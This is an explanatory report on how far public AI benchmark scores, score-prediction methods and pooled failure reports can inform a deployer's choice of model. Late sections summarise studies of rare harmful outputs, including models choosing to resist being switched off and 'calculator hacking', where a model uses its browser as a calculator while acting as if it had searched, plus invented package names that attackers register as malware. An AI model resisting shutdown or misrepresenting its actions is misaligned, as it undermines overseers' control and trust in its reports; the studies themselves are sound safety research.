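For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in September 2024 about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. The team recruited them by approaching people with relevant expertise, asking participants to recommend others (snowball sampling), and posting invitations on LinkedIn and X.

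All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, but a bad result usually counted for more than a good one. A low score could stop a deployment, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A high score was not enough to secure a deployment, and one scientist who worked on products said he got "very nervous" when people called a model launchable because of a benchmark. This makes sense because a model that can't read clear print will fail at any clinic, whereas one that reads print perfectly may still take the nurses' 1 literally.

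The participants did not entirely agree on whether benchmarks affect decisions. A software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to launch one, because of a benchmark. But when the researchers coded the transcripts, they marked 10 passages in which a decision followed directly from a benchmark result, 14 in which a result influenced a decision, and only 2 in which it had no influence. Some of these passages may concern academic research, where a method that doesn't beat the benchmark is hard to publish.

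The sample of 19 people, all in the United States and 16 of them men, is too small and narrow to show how common any of this is. Snowball sampling also tends to reach people who know one another and may think alike. The participants described their own conduct and may have made themselves sound more careful than they were. Few of them had decided against using benchmarks.

Later studies with other samples found much the same division of labour. Several people interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues in early 2025 used leaderboards to narrow down their first choice of model. None ran a full set of public benchmarks on a finished product, and one called such tests "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Pan and colleagues, who collected their data between April and November 2025, found that engineers tested the most powerful models available to them on their own task. Three quarters of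 the teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert opinion or on comparing versions with live users.

Deployers may also rely on scores more than they think they should. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam about choosing language models. The interviewees struggled to connect leaderboard scores with their own uses, but said that seeing raw scores would incline them to pick the top model and ignore others that might work equally well and suit the city's values better. The city's researchers therefore published ratings from one to five.

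*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that regulated institutions such as banks would struggle to test every new release themselves, and often have no contract with the company that offers the model. It therefore proposes a weighted combination of public benchmarks for the first screening, which internal evaluation would still follow.

### Whether the missing information would change the decision

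A score clearly omits information that deployers have or could get. It doesn't follow that the information would change what they decide. Its average value for choosing a model is roughly

**chance that it reverses the choice × gain when it does**

In the invented example with models A and B, a clinic that would otherwise have bought A avoids 14.3 errors per 100 forms by finding out how many of its forms are handwritten. If only one office in 20 would have made that mistake and the others would have chosen correctly anyway, checking avoids an average of about 0.7 errors per 100 forms. For an office with 1,000 forms a year, that is about seven errors. Avoiding them may not justify a week of someone's time if they are misspelt street names, but it would if they are wrong HIV results.

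Sometimes the chance of a reversal is zero. A model C that erred on 2% of ordinary forms and 5% of handwritten ones would beat both A and B on each kind. It would be the best choice for any mix of the two, so the clinic wouldn't need to know its own mix to decide which model to buy. Only a failure that the benchmark doesn't cover, such as misunderstanding the nurses' code, could change the decision.

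The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose models by testing them on their own work, yet 17 of the 20 chose closed models, and ten named models from Anthropic or OpenAI that were state of the art at the time. Someone who picked a model from the top of a public ranking would probably have chosen from much the same list. In Amsterdam, seven members of an advisory board rated ten criteria for choosing a model, and knowledge of the city's own data and context was among the two lowest, though the board later expressed interest in tests that used the city's documents.

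There is also evidence that local circumstances can reverse a ranking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act as an agent, and found that their order changed from one model to another. A company should therefore test the combination of model and scaffold it intends to use. But the same study found that a well-known leaderboard for coding agents can no longer separate its top entries. Choosing the wrong entry matters little if they are about equally good, but it may matter a lot if they are tied only on average, as A and B were. A company with 100 test tasks of its own will reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more.

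The case for local knowledge is stronger for decisions after the purchase, such as which answers the clerk should check and when to stop using the system, because these depend on where the model fails at that clinic. For the purchase itself, the strength of the case depends largely on how often a model that is better at one kind of work is worse at another.

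## The case that a few scores predict most others

If models kept roughly the same order from one kind of work to the next, a deployer could buy the model at the top of a public ranking and seldom regret it. Their order is fairly consistent across public benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was only slightly higher for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for two in different categories (0.68).

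If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two models picked at random rank in the same order on both benchmarks about 77% of the time. Epoch warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, and that some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. But a deployer choosing between this season's leading models is comparing much more similar ones. If their scores on the first benchmark are spread only a third as widely as those of the whole group, and the relationship between the benchmarks is the same, two of them rank in the same order on both only about 61% of the time.

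### One scale for models and benchmarks

This agreement led Epoch to combine benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method, which they applied to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty and a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside points that a model can win by guessing, the expected score is

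**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

A model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. It scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, close to zero when its capability is far below that point, and close to 100% when it is far above. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests they did take.

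Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, a model at 150 would score 50% and one at 160 would score 73%. Moving from 190 to 200 would raise the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. This is why Epoch says that benchmarks are poor at separating models whose scores are near the top. That small gain might still matter to a clinic, since the better model would make little more than a third as many errors.

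The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues call an oversimplification. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, examines what that number leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. The first component captured about half the variation, and all the listed benchmarks had similar weights in it. The second was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models that scored high on the second component did well at operating computers and other tasks with many steps, and less well at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the post calls this component "Claudiness".

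Other data show a similar pattern, though the exact share of variation explained depends on the models and benchmarks included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks.

### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) use this pattern to predict individual scores with a method they call BenchPress. They gathered 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They conclude that a model's values on two factors largely determine its scores on all the benchmarks. When they hid known scores and tried to recover them with different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest error. The first factor tracks general capability.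 The second separates kinds of work, with coding and long documents towards one end and web research and competition mathematics towards the other.

BenchPress fills in the table in five steps:

1. It replaces each percentage score s with log(s / (100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. Going from 95% to 98% then counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 60%.
2. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average of the known values and divides by their standard deviation. A value of 1 now means one standard deviation better than the average model tested on that benchmark.
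3. It averages each model's known values to get the model's overall standing.
4. It explains what the average misses by giving two numbers to each model and two to each benchmark. Multiplying the first numbers together, doing the same with the second and adding the results gives a correction. To find these numbers, it holds the benchmarks' fixed and solves for the models', then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large numbers stops it from fitting noise.
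5. It adds the correction to the model's average and reverses the first two steps to get a percentage.

Strictly, then, the final predictor uses three numbers per model, an average and the two in the correction.

Suppose a model's average is 0.8, its two numbers are 0.5 and −0.4, and a benchmark's two numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. The correction is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1, so the model should be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. If that average is 0.4 on the stretched scale (a score of 60%) and the standard deviation is 1, the prediction is 1.1, or 75%. Without the correction, it would be 77%.

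### How accurate the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining scores in their table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

A harder test imitated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, BenchPress learned only from older models and was then given a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The figure for ten understates the prediction error, because the known scores are counted as predictions with no error. For example, Grok 3 Beta's error was 0.5 points when BenchPress had been given ten of its 21 scores. The figure for five is less affected,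 since the typical model in the test had 34 scores.

BenchPress also predicted rankings well when scores were far enough apart. It put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs. About 23% of pairs differed by less than five points, and these figures imply that BenchPress ordered only roughly 56% of those correctly, little better than chance. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks. The method is therefore much better at ruling out weak models than at choosing between two strong ones. It also identified only about 72% of the models that belonged in a benchmark's top tenth.

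The prediction's median error of 4.6 points is what one would get by marking a random sample of about 40 answers from a model that is right 75% of the time. That is impressive for a method that never runs the model. But a clinic could get a similar estimate by marking 40 forms itself, and it would also see the model's mistakes.

### Why so few numbers are enough

The strongest case for aggregate scores extends this result to deployers' own tasks. The same few scores that predict most other benchmark results may also predict how well each model handles a clinic's forms. If so, the clinic's own tests would add little to what public scores already show about which model to choose.

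Whether the extension works depends on why benchmark scores correlate, and Epoch offers two explanations. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

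Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but a clinic can't expect the same improvements from a better model. In the deep world, a generally better model will also be better at maternity records, even if its developer has never seen one, whereas in the contingent world it will improve at them only if someone has trained it on something similar.

AI's history contains examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to predict the next word, overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, though such training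 might generalise well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention related work that links their own second factor to how much a model has been trained on the relevant kind of task.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) suggests that the large factor may partly be a proxy for model size, as it appeared to be in results from a public leaderboard of open models. A statistical model that separated size from ability removed this factor and predicted scores on new kinds of tasks better than an existing method based on size and principal components. A factor that tracks size would still help a deployer choose between a small model and a large one, but not between two large ones.

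Epoch proposes testing models on an unusual benchmark that none of them has trained on, to see whether the scores follow the general component, but outsiders don't know what models have trained on. A deployer's unpublished records come close to meeting the requirement, so private tests are the best available evidence on whether benchmark scores predict results at a site as they predict results on most other benchmarks.

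### Whether a site behaves like another benchmark

BenchPress cannot predict scores on a benchmark that has none yet, because its second step needs the average and spread of scores on that benchmark. From public scores alone, a clinic could learn which models are generally strong, but not whether a strong model gets 95% or 60% of the clinic's forms right. To find out, it would have to test some models itself.

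Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured how many models must be scored on a benchmark to predict the scores of other models, using 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known scores each. With scores from five models, the median error for other models was 5.8 points, and the range that should contain the true score 80% of the time was typically 32 points wide. With 20 models, the error fell to 4.7 points and the range to 23. A clinic that had tested five models on its own forms could therefore make a rough guess at how other models would score, if scores on its forms were as predictable as those on a public benchmark.

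Public benchmark scores may not predict how well a model does a deployer's work, because developers train towards those benchmarks. In the contingent world, that training alone could produce much of the agreement between the scores. Tests closer to a deployer's work give mixed results.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026), which sorted real chatbot requests into 143 work activities from the US government's classification of occupations. The ranking of models for each activity was generally similar to the average ranking, and one model, gpt-oss-120b, came first in 35 of the 37 activities that had a clear winner. The team also had an AI write test requests for 20 of these activities and for 20 others that the real requests didn't cover. Rankings on the two sets had an average correlation of 0.86. Models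 differed least on a group of activities that included maintaining medical records, so a clinic might lose little by choosing a lower-ranked model for that work.

The study covered only ten models, though, and a language model judged the answers. If the judge favors one style of answer, rankings will agree more across activities than users' own rankings would. The requests either came from public chats or had to contain everything needed to answer them, so they could hardly test a code that only one clinic's nurses know. Specific tests still added something. Wan and colleagues wrote tests for 43 occupations and compared the results with scores on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from people who do those jobs. The average correlation was 0.67, and in most cases the occupation tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did.

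In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested whether private data change a ranking of models. They work at Bundesdruckerei, a German company that serves the public sector, and built unpublished datasets to reflect the work of public administration. They ranked 39 models on public data alone, then again after adding the private data.

| | Summarising | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
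| Rank correlation between the two rankings | 0.914 | 0.877 |
| Models that moved five places or more | 12 (31%) | 16 (41%) |
| Models in both top tens | 7 | 6 |

An office that picked from the public top ten would have considered three or four models outside the top ten of the fuller ranking, even though the correlations look reassuring. The comparison also understates the effect of private data, because both rankings include the public data. Some of the movement between the rankings is noise, however. For answering questions, 16 models were statistically tied for first place. The ranking for summarising was more precise and had a clear winner, so chance is a less likely explanation for its changes.

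Rankings carried over less well in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which compared tests of common sense with other language tasks. A model's rank typically changed by six or seven places, and few models made the top three in both. Many of the models were small or old, including some from 2023, so the result may not apply to today's leading models.

Even when the ranking of models carries over from one test to another, their scores may not. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained six small models to choose between fixed options, such as which software tool to use. Stekel's development tests, drawn from the same pool as the training data, overestimated every model's score on a leaderboard's private tests. The smaller models did well for their size on mostly familiar skills but stayed near the bottom on new subjects. Stekel also wrote a program that used fixed rules instead of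 learning from data. It matched the smallest model on private tests of familiar skills but did little better than chance on an outside benchmark, which suggests that tricks that work only in one test's format can raise scores even when the test is private.

These private tests suggest that public rankings often carry over to broad kinds of work, though less reliably near the top. None of the tests came from a single site with its own codes and habits, so they don't show whether the rankings would hold at one clinic.

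### Where predictions break down

According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of strengths resembles no other model's in the table. Errors varied about 40-fold between models and were smaller for those with many known scores, a close match among the other models, and recent models to learn from. BenchPress also did worse on benchmarks where models' scores were widely spread, few models had results, or no other benchmark had a similar pattern of scores.

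*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) found the same dependence on similar models in a related task, predicting a benchmark's overall score from a few of its items. It compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. All did markedly worse when the new model was stronger than the models they had learned from, and few then beat a simple baseline. This is a serious weakness for buyers, who often want to know about the newest and strongest model. BenchPress's results on the 27 new releases show that a few scores from the new model can make up for much of this weakness.

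Some subjects are harder to predict than others. In a simpler exercise, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted each benchmark from the one most closely correlated with it. Most of these correlations were very high, with a median of 0.97. The five benchmarks with the weakest correlations included a set of safety tests, HealthBench (medical conversations) and OmniDocBench (document reading), all of which would matter to a clinic. HealthBench correlated most closely with a test of following links through long inputs, but the correlation was negative, at −0.79. This may just reflect which models happened to be tested on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that nearly any two benchmarks can appear closely related when only five leading models have been tested on both, so some of the high correlations may also be accidental.

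BenchPress can flag many of its own weak predictions by checking whether alternative methods agree and how much evidence the table holds for the model and the benchmark. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. Across all predictions, however, the range that should contain the true score 90% of the time was about 27 points wide, so for a prediction of 75% it would run from roughly 61% to 89%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have not tried the method on speech, robotics or scientific simulators, and they do not assume that two factors will still be enough as new models appear.

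### Small errors near the top of the scale

How much a typical error of 4.6 points matters depends on the score. If a clinic expects a model to get 95% of forms right but it gets only 90.4% right, the clinic would have to correct 96 of every 1,000 forms instead of 50, nearly twice the work it planned for.

The error may well be smaller when scores are near 100%. The BenchPress paper found that higher-scoring models were easier to predict. It found no clear link between a benchmark's typical score and the error in points, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). The paper doesn't separately report the error in failure rates for scores near 100%, and these two findings aren't enough to work it out.

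A prediction of 79.6% for a model whose true score is 75% understates the odds of failure by a factor of 1.3. If errors were about the same size everywhere on the stretched scale, a typical error would turn a true failure rate of 5% into a predicted rate of roughly 3.9% or 6.4%, and half of all predictions would be further off. An error of this size is much better than a possible doubling, but a clinic expecting 39 bad forms in every 1,000 would still receive 50.

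Even a perfectly accurate predicted score would not identify a failure mode, because it comes with no answers to inspect. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails. A clerk deciding whether to check the dates, the margins or the nurses' 1s would need to know what mistakes the model actually makes, either at the clinic or at another site where it fails in the same way.

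## The case that failures repeat and can be pooled

If another clinic has already found that a model misreads dates written vertically, the clerk could read its report and check those dates from her first day. Pooling (collecting failure reports or records from many sites in one place) would spare each site from discovering the same fault itself. Hayek didn't think an economy could solve its problem by "first communicating all this knowledge to a central board". His reasons apply less well to AI failures than to tin, because acting on knowledge of a failure doesn't use that knowledge up.

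A report of a model's failure can stay useful after someone acts on it. If one clinic stops giving the model vertical dates, the model will misread them just as often everywhere else, so the hundredth clinic to read the report gains as much from it as the first. Other local knowledge goes out of date when someone uses it. The shipper in Hayek's essay knows of a steamer about to sail half empty, but once he has filled it, that knowledge is worth nothing to anyone else. Prices also shift as people act on them, because they depend on everybody's current plans. When the cannery stops buying tin, it changes the price its manager was responding to.

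Failures repeat across sites because every site that runs a given model runs a copy of the same trained weights. With the same input and settings, an unchanged model has the same probability of failing wherever it runs. Sites differ in the share of their inputs that trigger the failure.

If a model misreads 40% of vertical dates, a clinic where 5% of forms contain one gets two misread forms in every 100, and a clinic where nobody writes dates that way gets none. Each clinic can count its own vertical dates once it knows they matter. A failure that can be stated as a rule like this is the kind of general knowledge that Hayek conceded to experts, even if a nurse discovered it.

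### What a pool shows and what it hides

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, and 500 sites use the model 1,000 times each. The chance that the failure occurs at a particular site is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or 9.5%. Together the sites have 500,000 uses, so the expected number of cases in the pool is 50.

| | One site (1,000 uses) | All 500 sites (500,000 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases | 0.1 | 50 |
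| Chance of at least one case | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| Chance of at least two cases | 0.5% | almost 100% |

About 48 sites would see the failure, and all but two or three of them would see it only once. A clerk who meets a strange error once has little reason to think it's more than a fluke, but someone with all 50 cases can look for what they have in common. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000, whereas a site that has seen none can't rule out a rate of 30 in 10,000. Even if people reported only one case in ten, the pool would contain about five on average.

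Now suppose that one site's template, the standard instructions it sends with every form, specifies the wrong date format. This causes 100 failures there and none anywhere else. Those failures affect 10% of the site's uses but only 0.02% of uses in the pool. If the model also makes ordinary errors in 4% of uses, the pool contains about 20,000 other failures. Chance typically moves that total up or down by about 140, so someone watching only the total would not notice another 100.

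If the records include the site's name, the fault is easy to find. The site has about 140 failures where the others average 40, and the highest count among the other 499 would be only around 60. The comparison also helps the site's staff, who may think 140 failures in every 1,000 uses is normal if they have had that many from the start. A smaller local fault can still go unnoticed. If the template caused ten failures instead of 100, the site would have about 50, and so would some 30 other sites by chance. The person who corrects the forms might notice that ten of the errors were in the same box, but a central analyst would have to read the forms to find that out.

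Hayek's complaint that statistics lump different things together applies to averages. A pool of failures can instead keep each case with its circumstances, as long as somebody recorded them.

Some failures can be pooled without anyone filing a report. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group the cases by theme. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the company's published rules for its models. This method works for failures that annoy the person in the conversation, but not for failures in software that passes forms to a model and stores the answers, because there are no user reactions to search.

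### How often different models fail alike

Sites don't all run the same model, and a report about one model helps the users of another only if both fail in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Counting only those questions excludes the agreement that comes from both models being correct. The researchers used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

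On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, two models that both erred would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. They actually did so 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, random choice would produce 12.7% agreement, but the actual average was 42.3%. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

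A hiring simulation shows why this can matter to someone who sees only one model. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms filling the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates. But if the models share a fault that makes them underrate a good candidate, the firms would have to pool their records to discover that all 20 had rejected her.

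Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions in a popular test on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Seven questions out of more than 12,000 can't explain averages like those above, but the most widely reported failures may still include some where the models were correct.

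Nikhil Garg, a member of Kim's team, has since co-written a paper questioning how much such figures mean. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that two models can appear to share errors merely because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. But suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each has a 60% chance of getting each harder question right. Both are then wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of questions, even though on any given question one model's error doesn't make the other's more likely.

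When Jo and colleagues gave each question its own difficulty, much of the excess agreement on both leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the result depends on which models are included. With OpenAI's models alone, the method treated the questions those models all got wrong as hard and found almost no excess agreement. The excess agreement returned as the researchers added other companies' models. They concluded that the Hugging Face models share errors beyond what difficulty explains, because those models still clustered by developer, but they could not tell whether the same is true of the Helm models.

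Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a clinic. If vertical dates are hard for every model, for whatever reason, a report of one model's failure on them is a fair warning about the rest. The distinction matters for failures on easy inputs, because another model may well handle those inputs correctly.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) dealt with one part of the problem by estimating, from other models' answers, how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks. They judged how alike two models' writing was by how much space a compression program saved when it packed their answers together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means always making the same mistakes, the pairs whose writing was most alike averaged 0.17 and the least alike averaged 0.09. Their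 correction doesn't remove the effect of some questions being harder overall, so these modest figures may still overstate how alike the models' mistakes are.

A deployer who reads about another model's failure wants to know how likely their own model is to make the same mistake. That probability is the chance that their model is also wrong, multiplied by the chance that it then gives the same wrong answer. If their model is right on 70% of the inputs the other model got wrong, then even if the two agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, only 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the other model's failures carry over.

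Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found even less overlap for one pair of models. They gave models science and trivia questions and looked for errors that a model repeated in all 15 attempts. The larger Llama 3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated every time. The users of one model can therefore pool such failures more safely than the users of different models can. Within a family of models, larger models made about as many of these consistent errors as smaller ones, while errors that varied between attempts became rarer.

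### Invented software packages

The best evidence that some failures carry over comes from software. Programmers install packages of code by name from public registries, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and publish malware under it. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated a nonexistent package as real when given a single request about it, though that request was chosen as an illustration.

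In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from four developers, all released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Together, the models invented 2,282 distinct names. All five invented the same 104, which made up under 5% of the names but 42% of the mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363). The remaining names averaged fewer than two mentions each, so most came from only one or two models.

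A company that blocked those 104 names would have stopped 42% of the bad suggestions in this test without knowing anything about its own programmers. It would stop a smaller share on new questions, because Churilov compiled the list from the same answers. Registries can protect everyone by refusing to accept a name. When Churilov sent an earlier list to the security team at PyPI, the main registry for Python, the team replied that 41 of the names could still be registered under its existing rules.

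The list also became public by accident for about six months, which allowed a rough test of the contrast with prices. Shippers would soon fill a half-empty steamer if its owner advertised the space. Outsiders registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. Publication made no visible difference, although the study was too small to detect a rise to less than about 10%. In any case, the models' probability of suggesting a name doesn't depend on who has read the list.

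Copies of a model tend to repeat each other's errors, which makes them less useful for checking one another. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this equivalent number is N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ), where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ten copies and a correlation of 0.68, it gives 1.4.

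A model from a different company may not be a much better check. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are partly due to surprising outcomes, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A person who fails on different inputs would be a more useful check, even if less accurate than the model.

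### Predicting failures before anyone reports them

Pooling reports has the disadvantage that somebody has to suffer each failure first. Developers would rather predict failures from tests, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent at the scale of deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring near misses. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts will look safe in any ordinary test, but for many kinds of answer one can calculate the probability directly from the model. Their method has four steps:

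1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p of the harmful answer.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among many more prompts, and convert that score back to a probability.

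The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts fails with probability 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−4, that factor is two-thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then fail with probability 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 with probability about 1.7%.

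Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of tests, 72% were that close, but some missed by so much that the average error was about 50-fold.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues had an AI write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, for fields such as sales and medicine. They took samples in which no prompt led the model to choose a harmful option in a multiple-choice scenario, such as resisting being switched off, and used them to forecast what share of the prompts would. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method. A central tester can therefore sample the differences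 between sites' instructions much as it samples anything else. But real businesses' instructions probably differ more than those a single AI writes, which would make the forecasts harder.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that when a rare and dangerous kind of input is missing from the test, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. On real user prompts labeled "toxic", the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven models tested. Reweighting could not close this coverage gap, but someone who has seen the rare input at their own site has information that the line lacks.

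Their remedy was to change the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that its worst failures would fall on the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Other researchers try to find rare failures with less testing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift testing towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

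### Replaying real conversations

A developer with many users can also test a new model on its pool of past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model wrote the next reply, and AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers repeated the count on real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

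When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. An older test uses prompts that had caused trouble before and covers only banned content, such as sexual material. For the subset of these changes that involved banned content, the replays were right 92% of the time and the older test 54%. The replays did less well against the assumption that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than that assumption on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better overall, largely because many rates hardly changed.

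Williams and colleagues made their worst prediction about "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, such as how the tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the live setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

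Copying a setup takes a lot of local detail. To replay programming work by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools. At first, when another AI tried to tell a genuine run from an imitation, it mistook the imitation for the genuine one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original conversation, the code and files from that moment, a record of past tool responses and permission to read from network services. A developer can collect all this from its own offices, but it would need a clinic's files to do the same for the clinic.

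OpenAI's pool also leaves out many deployers. The ChatGPT data exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files and anything that reaches the model through another company's software. A clinic that sends scanned forms through a registry's program would be excluded for more than one reason. The pool is also limited by its size. A sample of a million conversations has a 9.5% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million, so for such a failure OpenAI is no better placed than the single clinic was with its 1,000 forms.

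### When failures stop repeating

Models usually pick each word at random from several likely ones, so the same form may fail on one run and pass on the next. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't entirely prevent this. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gave a distinct output in about 24% of identical runs at that setting, and slight changes to the input raised the figure to 57%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that runs differ mainly at words to which the model gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and barely differ where one word is nearly certain.

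So failures repeat with a stable probability rather than on every run. If a form fails 30% of the time, a tester needs nine runs to be 95% sure of seeing a failure. This makes reports harder to confirm, and a developer who tries only once may dismiss a true one. But it doesn't help Hayek's argument, because statistics can convey a stable probability very well.

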